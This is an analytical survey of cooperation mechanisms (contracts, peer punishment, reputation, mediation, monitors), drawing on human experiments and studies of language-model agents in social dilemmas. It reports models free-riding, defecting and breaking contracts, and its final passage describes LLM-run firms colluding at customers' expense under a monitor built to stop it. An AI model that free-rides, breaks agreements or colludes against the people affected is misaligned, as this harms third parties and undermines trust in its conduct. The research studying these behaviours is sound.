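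The proof follows from what the proposer can gain. In the prisoner's dilemma of the first section, the players can get at most 4 in total. The proposer's partner gets 1 if it refuses the contract, so it won't accept less than that, and the proposer can get at most 3. It gets 3 by proposing a contract that heavily penalises defection and charges the partner 1 for signing. Any contract with a lower total would leave less for the proposer, so it chooses one that produces the full 4.

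The proposer therefore keeps all the gains from cooperation. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting payments to make the outcome fairer, though this might reduce the total gains. They also show that the theorem can fail if more than one agent can propose contracts, because an agent may then use one contract to strengthen its position before the next proposal.

Their experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. Besides the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, there were three games with many steps:

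- In Harvest, agents eat apples, which grow back faster when other apples are nearby.
- In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody removes waste from a river, which earns no reward.
- In Emergency Merge, cars block an ambulance that loses 100 for every unit of delay, while each car loses only 1.

The researchers wrote one type of contract for each game and let the agents choose the amount. In Cleanup, for example, the other agents jointly paid up to 0.2 for each piece of waste an agent removed. The experiments therefore test whether agents can learn to use a suitable contract, but not whether they can devise one.

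With standard training, contracts led to the best outcome in the prisoner's dilemma for all group sizes. Agents trained separately did much worse, as did agents that could give each other rewards without a contract. In Cleanup with four or eight agents, standard training did not work well, probably because agents had to choose contracts before they had learned how to behave under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore had the agents spend nine-tenths of their training under randomly chosen contracts before learning which ones to propose and accept.

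In the three longer games, contracts using this method did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise the total reward, except in Harvest with two agents, who had enough space to avoid competing and did best when trained separately. In the public goods game, the method did worse than the controller, especially in larger groups. Where contracts beat the controller, the controller had evidently not learned the best joint plan, since payments between agents cannot raise the maximum total reward.

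### Conduct that nobody can verify

Few real contracts meet the theorem's conditions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, note that contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be. Suppose careful work costs the supplier 80 and is worth 130 to the buyer, while careless work costs 70 and is worth 90. A court can verify only that the supplier delivered. The supplier then earns 10 more from careless work at any price, while the total gain falls from 50 to 20. An exit fee doesn't help, because the supplier pays it only after announcing that it is leaving, and it can work carelessly without announcing anything.

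Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, generalise this problem. They group together circumstances that a contract cannot distinguish and must therefore cover with the same rule. They assume that in some of these circumstances no available rule makes the best joint action an equilibrium for self-interested agents, so the agents' expected total payoff falls short of the maximum under every such rule. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the force of the argument depends on how often real contracts fit it.

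Huang and colleagues exclude settings where contracts can cover everything relevant, and settings where payments conditional on the right outcome can be unlimited. The theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues applies to the first kind of setting, so the two results are compatible. Huang and colleagues therefore claim in their abstract only that no "realistic" mechanism can remove the loss. The conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* uses "common" instead of "realistic". *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), a marketplace simulation, omits this qualification when it cites the result as a limit on all mechanisms under incomplete contracts.

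Better verification can close the gap. Under the rule for fines in the first section, a fine of 40 cancels the supplier's gain of 10 from careless work if inspections catch it one time in four. The inspections are worthwhile only if they cost less than the 30 they save. A buyer that notices poor work can also switch suppliers, even without proof that would satisfy a court.

Huang and colleagues tested their argument on five language models that, like those in the study by Tewolde and colleagues, negotiated contracts with one another. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, players chose between high and low effort as well as between cooperating and defecting, but contracts could not depend on effort. Models instructed to maximise their own payoff cooperated 82% of the time under enforced contracts, but they often made little effort and earned only 63% as much as models that had no contract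 and were instructed to maximise the group's total. Under enforced contracts, models given these two instructions differed by 60 percentage points on the study's efficiency measure. When effort was not part of the game, the difference was 16 points and could have been due to chance.

Models given neither instruction averaged 9% efficiency in the game with hidden effort when there was no contract, 87% with an enforced contract and 89% with an unenforced agreement. Most of them apparently made the effort once they had agreed to cooperate, although nobody could check it. The loss from incomplete contracts was therefore large mainly for models instructed to be selfish.

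Contracts also failed because models chose poor terms. In a fishing game where a contract could specify the best catch exactly, they often set the limit too low. When an enforced contract was inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds.

Huang and colleagues recommend building agents that give weight to others' welfare. In their model, such an agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff. The supplier in the example would choose careful work if λ were above 1/3, because careful work lowers its own payoff by 10 and raises the total by 30. In their experiments, they produced this behaviour by instructing agents directly, in games where the outcome with the highest total was also best for each player. They acknowledge that a selfish agent can exploit such agents, and suggest that agents inspect each other's code before agreeing to work together.

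## Peer punishment in public goods games

The contracts in the previous section need someone to write them and a way to collect the payments. Members of a group can also penalise one another directly if they can see what each member does and can make a defector worse off. Economists usually study this with the public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group.

### One round of the game

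Four group members receive 20 tokens each. Without seeing the others' choices, each decides how many tokens to put into a common project and keeps the rest. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including members who put in nothing. A contributed token therefore produces 1.6 tokens for the group but costs its contributor 0.6.

In a second stage, the members see what each of them contributed and may assign punishment points. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 tokens from the target. These rules come from *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008).

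| | First member | Each of the other three | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All contribute 20** | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| **First member contributes nothing** | 44 | 24 | 116 |
| **The same, and each of the others assigns the first member two points** | 26 | 22 | 92 |
| **Nobody contributes** | 20 | 20 | 80 |

The first member gains 12 tokens by free-riding, so four points cancel the gain. More generally, cancelling the gain takes one point for every five tokens withheld. The six points in the table leave the free rider with 26 tokens, compared with the 32 that contributing would have earned.

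### Who pays for the punishment

A contributor who leaves the punishing to the other two keeps 24 tokens instead of 22. The other two still assign four points, which is just enough. This is called second-order free-riding, in which a member benefits from the cooperation that punishment brings while others pay for the punishment.

Members who punish can recover the cost if the group stays together. A free rider who starts contributing 20 tokens gives each of the others 8 more per round, so even a member who paid for all six points alone would recover the cost one round later. But each member would prefer somebody else to pay. In a known last round, punishing can't bring any later gain, so rational members don't punish and therefore don't contribute. The backward reasoning of the first section implies that they do neither in earlier rounds. Members could punish those who fail to punish, but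 this also costs tokens, so the same problem returns.

Punishment also destroys earnings. Each punishment point here removes 4 tokens from the group, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, whereas an authority that collects a fine keeps the money. The group earns 48 more tokens a round with full contribution than with none, and twelve points would cancel that gain.

### People who punish at their own expense

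Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play the game in groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In some sessions the groups stayed together. In others, a computer formed new groups every round, so a punisher had almost no chance of benefiting from the target's later contributions. The contribution stage was the same as above, but each punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings from that stage, and the total the punisher paid rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten.

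| Mean contribution, out of 20 | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed groups** | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| **New groups every round** | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Among people in fixed groups, 82.5% contributed everything in the last round with punishment, and 53% contributed nothing in the last round without it. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the usual decline in contributions to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but want to contribute slightly less than the others.

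Part of the effect came from the threat alone. When Fehr and Gächter introduced punishment halfway through a session, contributions jumped in the very next round, before anyone had a chance to punish. People also responded to actual punishment. In fixed groups, those who had held something back and received punishment points contributed more in the next round in 89% of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average. Some of them might have contributed more anyway, since a person who contributes unusually little in one round will often contribute more in the next.

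The size of the punishment may explain why fixed groups did better. Their members received about 0.42 punishment points for each token they contributed below the others' average. At average earnings, each point removed roughly 3 tokens, so withholding a token cost a member about 1.3 tokens in punishment and saved 0.6. In the groups that changed every round, withholding a token cost only about 0.65 tokens, barely more than it saved.

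In the first round, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. Fixed groups were ahead by the fourth round and finished about 20% ahead. Changing groups needed nine rounds to get ahead and finished with a gain of about 10%. A group that expects to meet only two or three times may therefore earn less if it allows punishment.

People kept punishing even when Fehr and Gächter made sure that no two participants would meet again, and some punished in the last round. Fehr and Gächter think anger is the reason. They asked 33 other people to imagine contributing 16 tokens in a group where two members gave similar amounts and the fourth gave 2. The median anger towards the fourth member was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Second-order free-riding does less damage among people like these because many of them will pay to punish without expecting anything in return.

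### Choosing a group with sanctions

In an experiment published in 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach asked whether people would join a group in which others could punish them. Eighty-four people, divided into sets of twelve, played 30 rounds. Each round, they chose between a group with sanctions and a group without, then decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to their group's project. The project multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on punishing or rewarding each other. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the recipient, and each token spent on reward gave the recipient one. Before any sanctions, a member earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

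Many people avoided the sanctioning group at first, but 93% chose it in the last round. They contributed 19.3 tokens on average and earned 51.4. The few in the other group contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). Five laboratories reproduced all the main results. In Oxford, only 64% of participants chose the sanctioning group in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the sanctioning group's earnings advantage could have been due to chance. Valencia was one of the five successful laboratories, although members of the sanctioning group there contributed only 10.7 tokens on average.

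People chose their own group, so some of the difference in contributions may reflect who joined each one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people will accept sanctions than of how much sanctions change their behaviour. Fehr and Gächter's design is better for measuring that change, because the same people played with and without punishment.

### Punishment of cooperators

Herrmann and colleagues ran the game from the start of this section with 1,120 students in 16 cities. They counted punishment as antisocial when the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Some cities, including Boston, had very little antisocial punishment, but in others people punished those who contributed as much as they did or more as harshly as they punished free riders. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of the tokens across cities, and they were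 lower where antisocial punishment was more common.

Punishing contributors weakens deterrence in the same way as the wrongful findings in the first section. If contributors in the numerical round receive three punishment points each, deterring free-riding takes seven points instead of four. In line with this, punished low contributors raised their contributions less in cities with more antisocial punishment, and the increase was statistically significant in only 11 of the 16 cities.

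Revenge seems to be one cause of antisocial punishment. People who were punished in one round assigned more of it in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but could guess that it was the high contributors. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation.

### Reward in repeated play

In 2009, Rand, Dreber and colleagues compared reward with punishment in repeated games where players could recognise each other from round to round. Reward kept contributions as high as punishment did, and players earned more with it. Comparing earnings favours reward, though, if a reward is worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver, because players can raise their joint earnings by exchanging rewards even if nobody contributes.

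Reward has done less well in experiments with anonymous givers. According to *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding*, rewards raised contributions only temporarily in one such experiment, and in another worked only when they were worth more than they cost. Reward has its own second-order problem, which reputation can reduce. Givers who can be identified have an additional reason to reward, because future partners learn that they reward cooperation.

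Groups may not always need punishment or reward to cooperate. In *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017) obtained high cooperation over many rounds with a simple message appealing to the players' goodwill.

### Language models offered the same choice

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted the experiment of Gürerk and colleagues to language models available between January and March 2025. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds with the same payoffs as in the human experiment. Each agent saw its own decisions, reasons and results from the previous five rounds, including any punishment it had received. It also saw anonymous records of the other agents.

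The first four models in the table are conventional language models. The rest are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The figures are averages over five runs, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which had one run each.

| Model | Mean contribution | Chose sanctioning group | Free riders | Earnings per round |
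|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |

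Every reasoning model contributed less than every conventional one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation and may hinder it. But in their results, o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more. The models also differ in size, developer and training, any of which could account for some of the gap.

People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. All the models did the reverse. GPT-4o almost never punished, while GPT-4o-mini assigned one punishment token for every two reward tokens. GPT-4o-mini's contributions alone would have brought each agent about 49 tokens a round, but each earned only 41.4. Rewards moved tokens between agents, so punishment must account for nearly all of the loss. GPT-4o agents contributed less than GPT-4o-mini agents but earned almost 7 tokens more.

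Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the reasons that agents gave for their decisions. Agents in groups where cooperation grew were 63 percentage points more likely to mention promoting cooperation than agents in groups where it collapsed. Agents in the collapsing groups more often mentioned equilibrium strategies and benefiting from others' contributions. In one example from the group without sanctions, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". These reasons fit the behaviour, but they may not have caused it. Cooperation also collapsed mainly among o1-mini agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

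### Punishment without a gain in contributions

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, working draft, June 2026) tests Herrmann and colleagues' game on openly available Qwen 2.5 models in six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Level-k theory ranks players by how many steps of reasoning about others they take, and Teo argues that each model stays at one level throughout a game.

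In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised last-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. It did not raise the agents' contributions at any size. They contributed between 8.0 and 15.6 tokens without punishment, and between 0.3 and 2.3 tokens less with it. Most already contributed more than 8 of their 20 tokens without punishment, so they had no room for the human gain of about 12 tokens. They did have room for a smaller one.

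At 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Revenge doesn't seem to be the cause, because agents that received punishment points in one round were no more likely to assign them in the next. At 32 billion parameters, agents that contributed less received more punishment. Calling the points "fees" or "deductions" made no consistent difference. Teo treats the findings on who received punishment as tentative. The software also recorded some unreadable answers as zero punishment.

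### Mechanism, prompt or agent

Peer punishment can raise contributions only if low contributors receive more of it than high contributors and members expect it or react to it. The first condition clearly held only at the largest of Teo's six model sizes. At 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, punishment hardly depended on contributions. At 1.5 billion, agents received about 0.6 more punishment points for each additional token they contributed. If each point took 3 tokens from the agent punished, as the rules state, an agent would have done better to contribute less.

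At 32 billion parameters, agents lost more by withholding a token than they gained. Each token withheld saved 0.6 tokens but drew about 0.25 punishment points, which took away 0.75 tokens. Contributions still didn't rise, perhaps because of how the agents were prompted. The prompts that Teo prints for the contribution decision describe the project and the previous contributions, but mention neither the punishment stage nor any points received. Agents learn about punishment from a separate prompt, after they have contributed. They had no stated reason to expect it, unlike the people in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, who contributed more as soon as they heard about it. Teo also doesn't report whether agents changed their contributions after receiving points, so the experiment can't show whether they would react to punishment they knew about.

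The agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* did have this information. With o1-mini, the weakness lay partly in the mechanism, because agents could avoid punishment by choosing the other group, and usually did. An agent gains nothing by being the first to join the sanctioning group, because it has nobody there to cooperate with. The prompt may also have contributed, because it used the name "a public goods game", which textbooks associate with free-riding, whereas Fehr and Gächter used neutral terms such as "project" and "points". However, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found largely the same patterns in Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini when they presented the game as a story.

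It is also unclear how much the sanctions helped the models that cooperated. Sanctions were available to at least some agents in every condition, and GPT-4o contributed steadily with almost no punishment.

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested somewhat newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3. They let only one agent in each group of five, the manager, punish and reward, so the other members couldn't leave the job to each other. Grok 3 agents contributed something 16% of the time with no manager and no communication, and 100% of the time with a manager. But the groups with managers could also exchange messages, and messages alone raised the rate to 95%. For Qwen Plus, the rate was 62% with messages alone and between 56% and 76% with a manager as well, depending on how the group got its manager.

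Groups that mixed different models provide a cleaner comparison, because their agents could exchange messages whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, agents contributed something at least 99% of the time. Without one, the rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in every mix that included Qwen Plus, but only half a point lower in the mix that didn't. Enforcement therefore seems to help when a group contains persistent free riders. However, the manager could reward as well as punish, and the measure counts even a single-token contribution as cooperation.

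Developers have since released successors to all these models, which may behave differently. Even for people, researchers disagree about how much the penalties themselves matter. Dong, Zhang and Tao (2016) studied institutional rewards and punishments in *The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game* and found that self-interest and the behaviour of others were enough to explain how contributions changed. An experiment on current models could separate these influences by stating the punishment rule before agents contribute, assigning points at random, and comparing the next contributions of agents that did and didn't receive points.

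## Enforcement rules compared on language-model agents

The experiments on peer punishment used different models, games and prompts, which makes it hard to compare punishment with other remedies. Tewolde and colleagues tested the same six language models on the same games under each of several remedies: repeated play, reputation, contracts, and mediation, in which agents may delegate their move to a third party. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points and never named the games.

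One game was the prisoner's dilemma of the first section. There were three others:

- In the public goods game, three players each keep one unit or contribute it. Contributions grow by half and all three share them equally, so each player gets 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If they name the same price, each earns it. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. When both name 5, a seller gains 1 by switching to 4, and the same reasoning then takes both sellers down to 2.
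- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a business while the owner decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If the investor pays in and the owner keeps everything, the owner gets 20 and the investor nothing.

### How each mechanism supports cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome gives every player more than an equilibrium of the original game does, then repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts each have an equilibrium that produces that outcome. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. The proof uses versions of permanent retaliation, in which players return to the original equilibrium after a defection.

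In the experiments, models had access to only the last three rounds, so the threatened retaliation might last no longer than that. With a 0.8 chance of another round, three rounds of retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma reduce a defector's payoff by 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 on average, which is still more than the gain of 1 from defecting.

Under reputation, players meet a different partner each round and see part of that partner's record. In the proof, everyone starts in good standing, and a player loses that standing by defecting against a partner who has it. Players cooperate with those in good standing and defect against the rest. A defector therefore gains once and then loses the cooperation of its later partners.

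To apply this rule, a player has to know whether an earlier defection was justified. If agent A defected against agent B, the defection was justified if B had already lost its good standing. An observer can tell only from B's record, and perhaps from the records of B's earlier partners. Tewolde and colleagues tested a fuller version of reputation that includes these records and a simpler one that shows only the current partner's own games. They prove a weaker result for the simpler version: no player gains by being the only one to abandon cooperation, but players might prefer not to carry out the punishment that deters it.

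A mediator follows a rule that everyone knows in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable rule is to cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. The table gives the row player's payoff.

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
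| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the other two choices, and it is the best choice if the other player delegates too. A player can't exploit a delegating partner by defecting, because the mediator would then defect as well.

Contracts change the payoffs so that cooperating is in each agent's interest once everyone has signed. The models had to design the contracts and mediators. Each model proposed one, all the models voted on the proposals, and the winner became available to the whole group.

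Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, as it does in the repeated game. If the other player always defects, a good record brings no benefit. The last column of the table shows that delegating and defecting both give a payoff of 1 against a defector, so a player has no reason to switch to the mediator. Signing a contract has no effect if the other player refuses to sign. The theorem therefore shows only that cooperation between rational agents is possible under each mechanism.

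### What the six models achieved

The table shows how much of the gain from cooperation the models obtained, calculated from their average payoffs. A score of 0% means everyone defected, and 100% means everyone cooperated. The last column shows the average after simulated selection among the models.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
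|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| **Fuller reputation** | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| **Simpler reputation** | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediation** | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had found free-riding mainly among reasoning models. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train conventional models on text that reasoning models produced. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game.

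Repetition did best of all in the trust game but poorly in the public goods game. One reason may be that a player who stops contributing in order to punish a free rider also hurts the third player, who may have contributed.

Nearly all of contracts' lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. In that game, all three players may have to delegate before the mediator contributes for them, and GPT-4o and Qwen3 often didn't. Across the four games, GPT-4o obtained only 24% of the gain under mediation, while the two Gemini versions, Claude and GPT-5.2 obtained between 76% and 87%. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best choice, then picked at random to "stay unpredictable". Contracts made this kind of mistake less likely, because the players usually signed the winning contract and could then easily see which action had the higher payoff.

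A group needed only one good proposal. For the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the mediators that models proposed made delegating an equilibrium. Contracts for the public goods game made contributing the best choice 94% of the time, but most models wrote a contract that worked for the trust game only 50% to 67% of the time.

To simulate selection, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models. Over 1,000 steps, they increased the share of models that earned more than average and reduced the share of those that earned less, as if users were switching to the higher-earning models. Without a mechanism, selection removed the few cooperators. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed the models that failed to cooperate, because the remaining models did well with each other.

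Selection also changed which models did well. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3 started with the second-highest earnings and finished with the second-lowest. It may have gained at first from partners that accepted poor terms. Claude averaged 0.85 in this game under contracts, less than the 1 that each player gets if nobody contributes.

The near-perfect scores after selection were calculated from payoffs that the six models had already earned against each other. No model learned during selection, and nobody introduced a new one built to exploit the others. The scores are therefore good evidence that the less cooperative of these models would lose users, but weak evidence that cooperation would survive agents designed to undermine it. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate such scores for reputation, because the models played in changing groups and their payoffs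 against each individual opponent could not be separated.

### Why more information about past conduct helped less

According to the theorem, the fuller records should have helped, since they let players tell justified defections from unjustified ones. Instead, the fuller version did 9 percentage points worse than the simpler one, but this is weak evidence of harm because the error margins are 10 points for the fuller version and 14 for the simpler one. Nearly two thirds of the gap comes from the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues also tried five combinations of memory length and continuation probability in the prisoner's dilemma, and the fuller version did better in two of them.

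Both versions did much worse than repetition, and the models' choices suggest why. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Although a bad record hurt an agent, a good one brought no visible advantage, so the agent had little reason to protect it.

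In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except the two Gemini versions free-rode or undercut at least half the time. After such a start, most records contain defections. A model that treats all defections alike gains nothing from seeing the records of its partner's former partners, and the additional defections may make it more pessimistic.

The format of the fuller record may have made matters worse. It was a nested list in which each past game contained the opponent's earlier games, and those contained the earlier games of that opponent's opponents. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long histories badly, and point out that people also tend to judge others by simple rules. Under reputation, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about what other players intended, an unusually high rate.

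They also report that reputation worked better with a shorter memory and a lower chance of another round. The second finding is odd, because a lower chance of another round should weaken the threat of future punishment. The pattern is clear only for the simpler version, where the share of the gain fell from 54% to 41% and then 32% as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.9. The fuller version did worst at 0.8. Agents kept the same identity in all these tests, so none could escape a bad record by taking a new name.

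### A market with eight sets of rules

The games in this benchmark have at most four actions, and most of the models' partners were trying to earn points. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (July 2026) describes a more complicated setting in which some agents defect regardless of how it affects their own payoff. Eighteen agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, trade for 200 rounds with instructions to maximise their own utility. Each agent can make one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit, and gains 3 from each unit it consumes of the other two. An agent that makes two units and swaps them for one unit of each of the other goods earns 3 + 3 − 2 = 4.

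Each agent barters with seven to nine neighbours. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. All agents can send messages, and each sees its own history with every partner.

From round 51, the simulation includes four programs that always defect. Their number rises to eight in round 101 and 16 in round 151, when they make up almost half of the market. They are Byzantine agents in the sense used in the first section, since no fine changes what they do.

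The table gives the utility of the average honest agent, added up over the rounds.

| Rules | How they work | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mediation** | If both agents delegate a trade, a mediator carries it out | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| **Choice of neighbours** | Agents see reputation scores and can drop neighbours or ask for new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
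| **Monitor** | Warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6, then suspension for three rounds | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| **Communication only** | Messages and each agent's own history with its partners | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| **Contracts** | An agent that breaks a signed contract pays the other 6 | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| **Public reputation** | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| **Complaints to a judge** | Filing costs 1; a guilty agent pays 5 and the victim gets 3; a false complaint costs a further 2 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
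| **Costly sanctions** | An agent anonymously spends 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The penalties look large enough to deter a rational agent. An agent that withholds one unit can swap it for another good, so it gains at most 3. The judge's penalty of 5 outweighs that gain if victims win a case after more than 60% of defections. A victim gains 3 − 1 = 2 from a successful complaint and loses 3 from a failed one, so complaining is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 60%. The judge decides from a public record of trades, so honest complaints should nearly always succeed.

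The paper attributes the poor result for the judge to agents being put off by the fee and the risk of a fine, and the poor result for costly sanctions to second-order free-riding. Neither explanation accounts for the size of the losses. If agents had hardly used these rules, they should have earned about as much as with communication alone. They earned far less, even in the first 50 rounds, before the fixed defectors arrived. Perhaps they punished more than the paper implies, which would have lowered earnings because each sanction destroys 4 units of utility. Or those two runs may have gone badly by chance.

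The simulation ran each set of rules only once, so the differences between them may well be due to chance. The gap of 25 between contracts and public reputation is no evidence that either works better. The gap of 871 between mediation and costly sanctions is harder to dismiss, but a single run gives no way to estimate how much of it would recur. The simulation also used only one model, and another might struggle with different rules.

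The formula for public reputation also had a weakness. Each new score is 0.9 times the old score, plus 0.1 if the latest trade succeeded. Newcomers start with a perfect score of 1, so the fixed defectors looked trustworthy when they arrived. An agent that defects in its first five trades still has a score of 0.59.

Mediation had several advantages besides its rule. The mediator charged nothing, never failed and had no interests of its own, and agents could trust it to swap the goods simultaneously. Each agent earned about 1.7 more per round with mediation than with communication alone, so a fee of that size, 22% of earnings under mediation, would have cancelled the gain. The prompt also told agents that delegation was their "strongest tool against defection" and gave a sensible mediator design as an example. Tewolde and colleagues gave their models no such advice.

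Agents delegated 58% of their trades to a mediator. None of the remaining trades ended in defection, which the paper attributes to the mediator's availability as a deterrent. But nothing deters the fixed defectors, so honest agents must also have learned to avoid trading directly with them. In a second phase, language models played saboteurs. Under mediation, the honest agents still gained from trading, though less than before in most versions.

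### Why contracts led in one study and trailed in the other

Contracts brought the six models from 7% to 80% of the possible gain, but the agents in the market did 7% worse with contracts than with communication alone. The six models' 7% baseline comes from games played once, with no messages or history, while the agents in the market dealt with the same neighbours for 200 rounds, remembered who had cheated them and could warn others. The market agents already had repetition and a simple form of reputation, so contracts had less to improve.

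Contracts also took more work in the market. In the benchmark, players voted on proposals and signed one contract that covered the whole game. In the market, two agents had to propose, review and sign a separate contract for each deal. Agents created 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 and let 725 expire. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 under communication alone. They must have chosen larger or better trades, because their utility fell by much less than the number of trades did.

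Contracts compared better when there were more defectors. In the first 50 rounds, with no fixed defectors, agents with contracts earned 15% less than agents with communication alone. In the last 50, with 16 defectors, they earned 1% more, because their utility had risen slightly while that of the agents with communication alone had fallen by 11%. This is what one would expect if contracts reduce utility somewhat but protect against defectors, although single runs can't confirm it.

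Results from the benchmark's stag hunt support the same conclusion. Cooperating is each player's best choice if the other cooperates, so players need confidence in each other but no enforcement. Each gets 5 when both cooperate. The models averaged 3.7 without a mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, and about 4.9 with either version of reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen3 handled contracts poorly, earning no more than 3.5 each with them.

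The two kinds of contract also worked differently. In the benchmark, software added the payments to the players' scores, so nobody could avoid them, and the models could set the payments at any whole number of points. According to the market paper, software enforced delivery under signed contracts, but the paper also reports that agents broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that fell due (21%). Evidently an agent could still refuse to deliver and pay the penalty. The penalty was always 6, but an agent could gain up to 9 by withholding three units. Fixed defectors may also have broken some of the contracts, and a penalty compensates their victims but doesn't stop them.

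### A monitor with escalating penalties

The monitor came third in the market simulation. It acted on its own, so victims did not have to pay for complaints or sanctions. It intervened when an agent defected in more than 40% of its recent trades, defected against the same partner three times within five rounds, or produced or traded too little. Utility under the monitor was the same as the baseline at first and 13% higher at the end, perhaps because suspensions temporarily removed some of the fixed defectors.

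Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) designed the original version, in *Institutional AI*, to prevent collusion. In their experiment, two firms run by language models gain by cooperating at their customers' expense, so the rules have to break up cooperation between the agents instead of protecting it.

The firms compete in a Cournot market, in which each chooses how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Suppose they sell two goods, each priced at 100 minus its total output. The first firm can make good A for 40 a unit and good B for 50, and the second has the opposite costs. If each firm chooses the most profitable output given the other's, it produces 23.3 units of its cheaper good and 13.3 of the other. Both goods then sell for 63.3, and each firm earns 722 a round. If the firms instead divide the market and each makes 30 units of only its cheaper good, the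 price rises to 70 and each earns 900.

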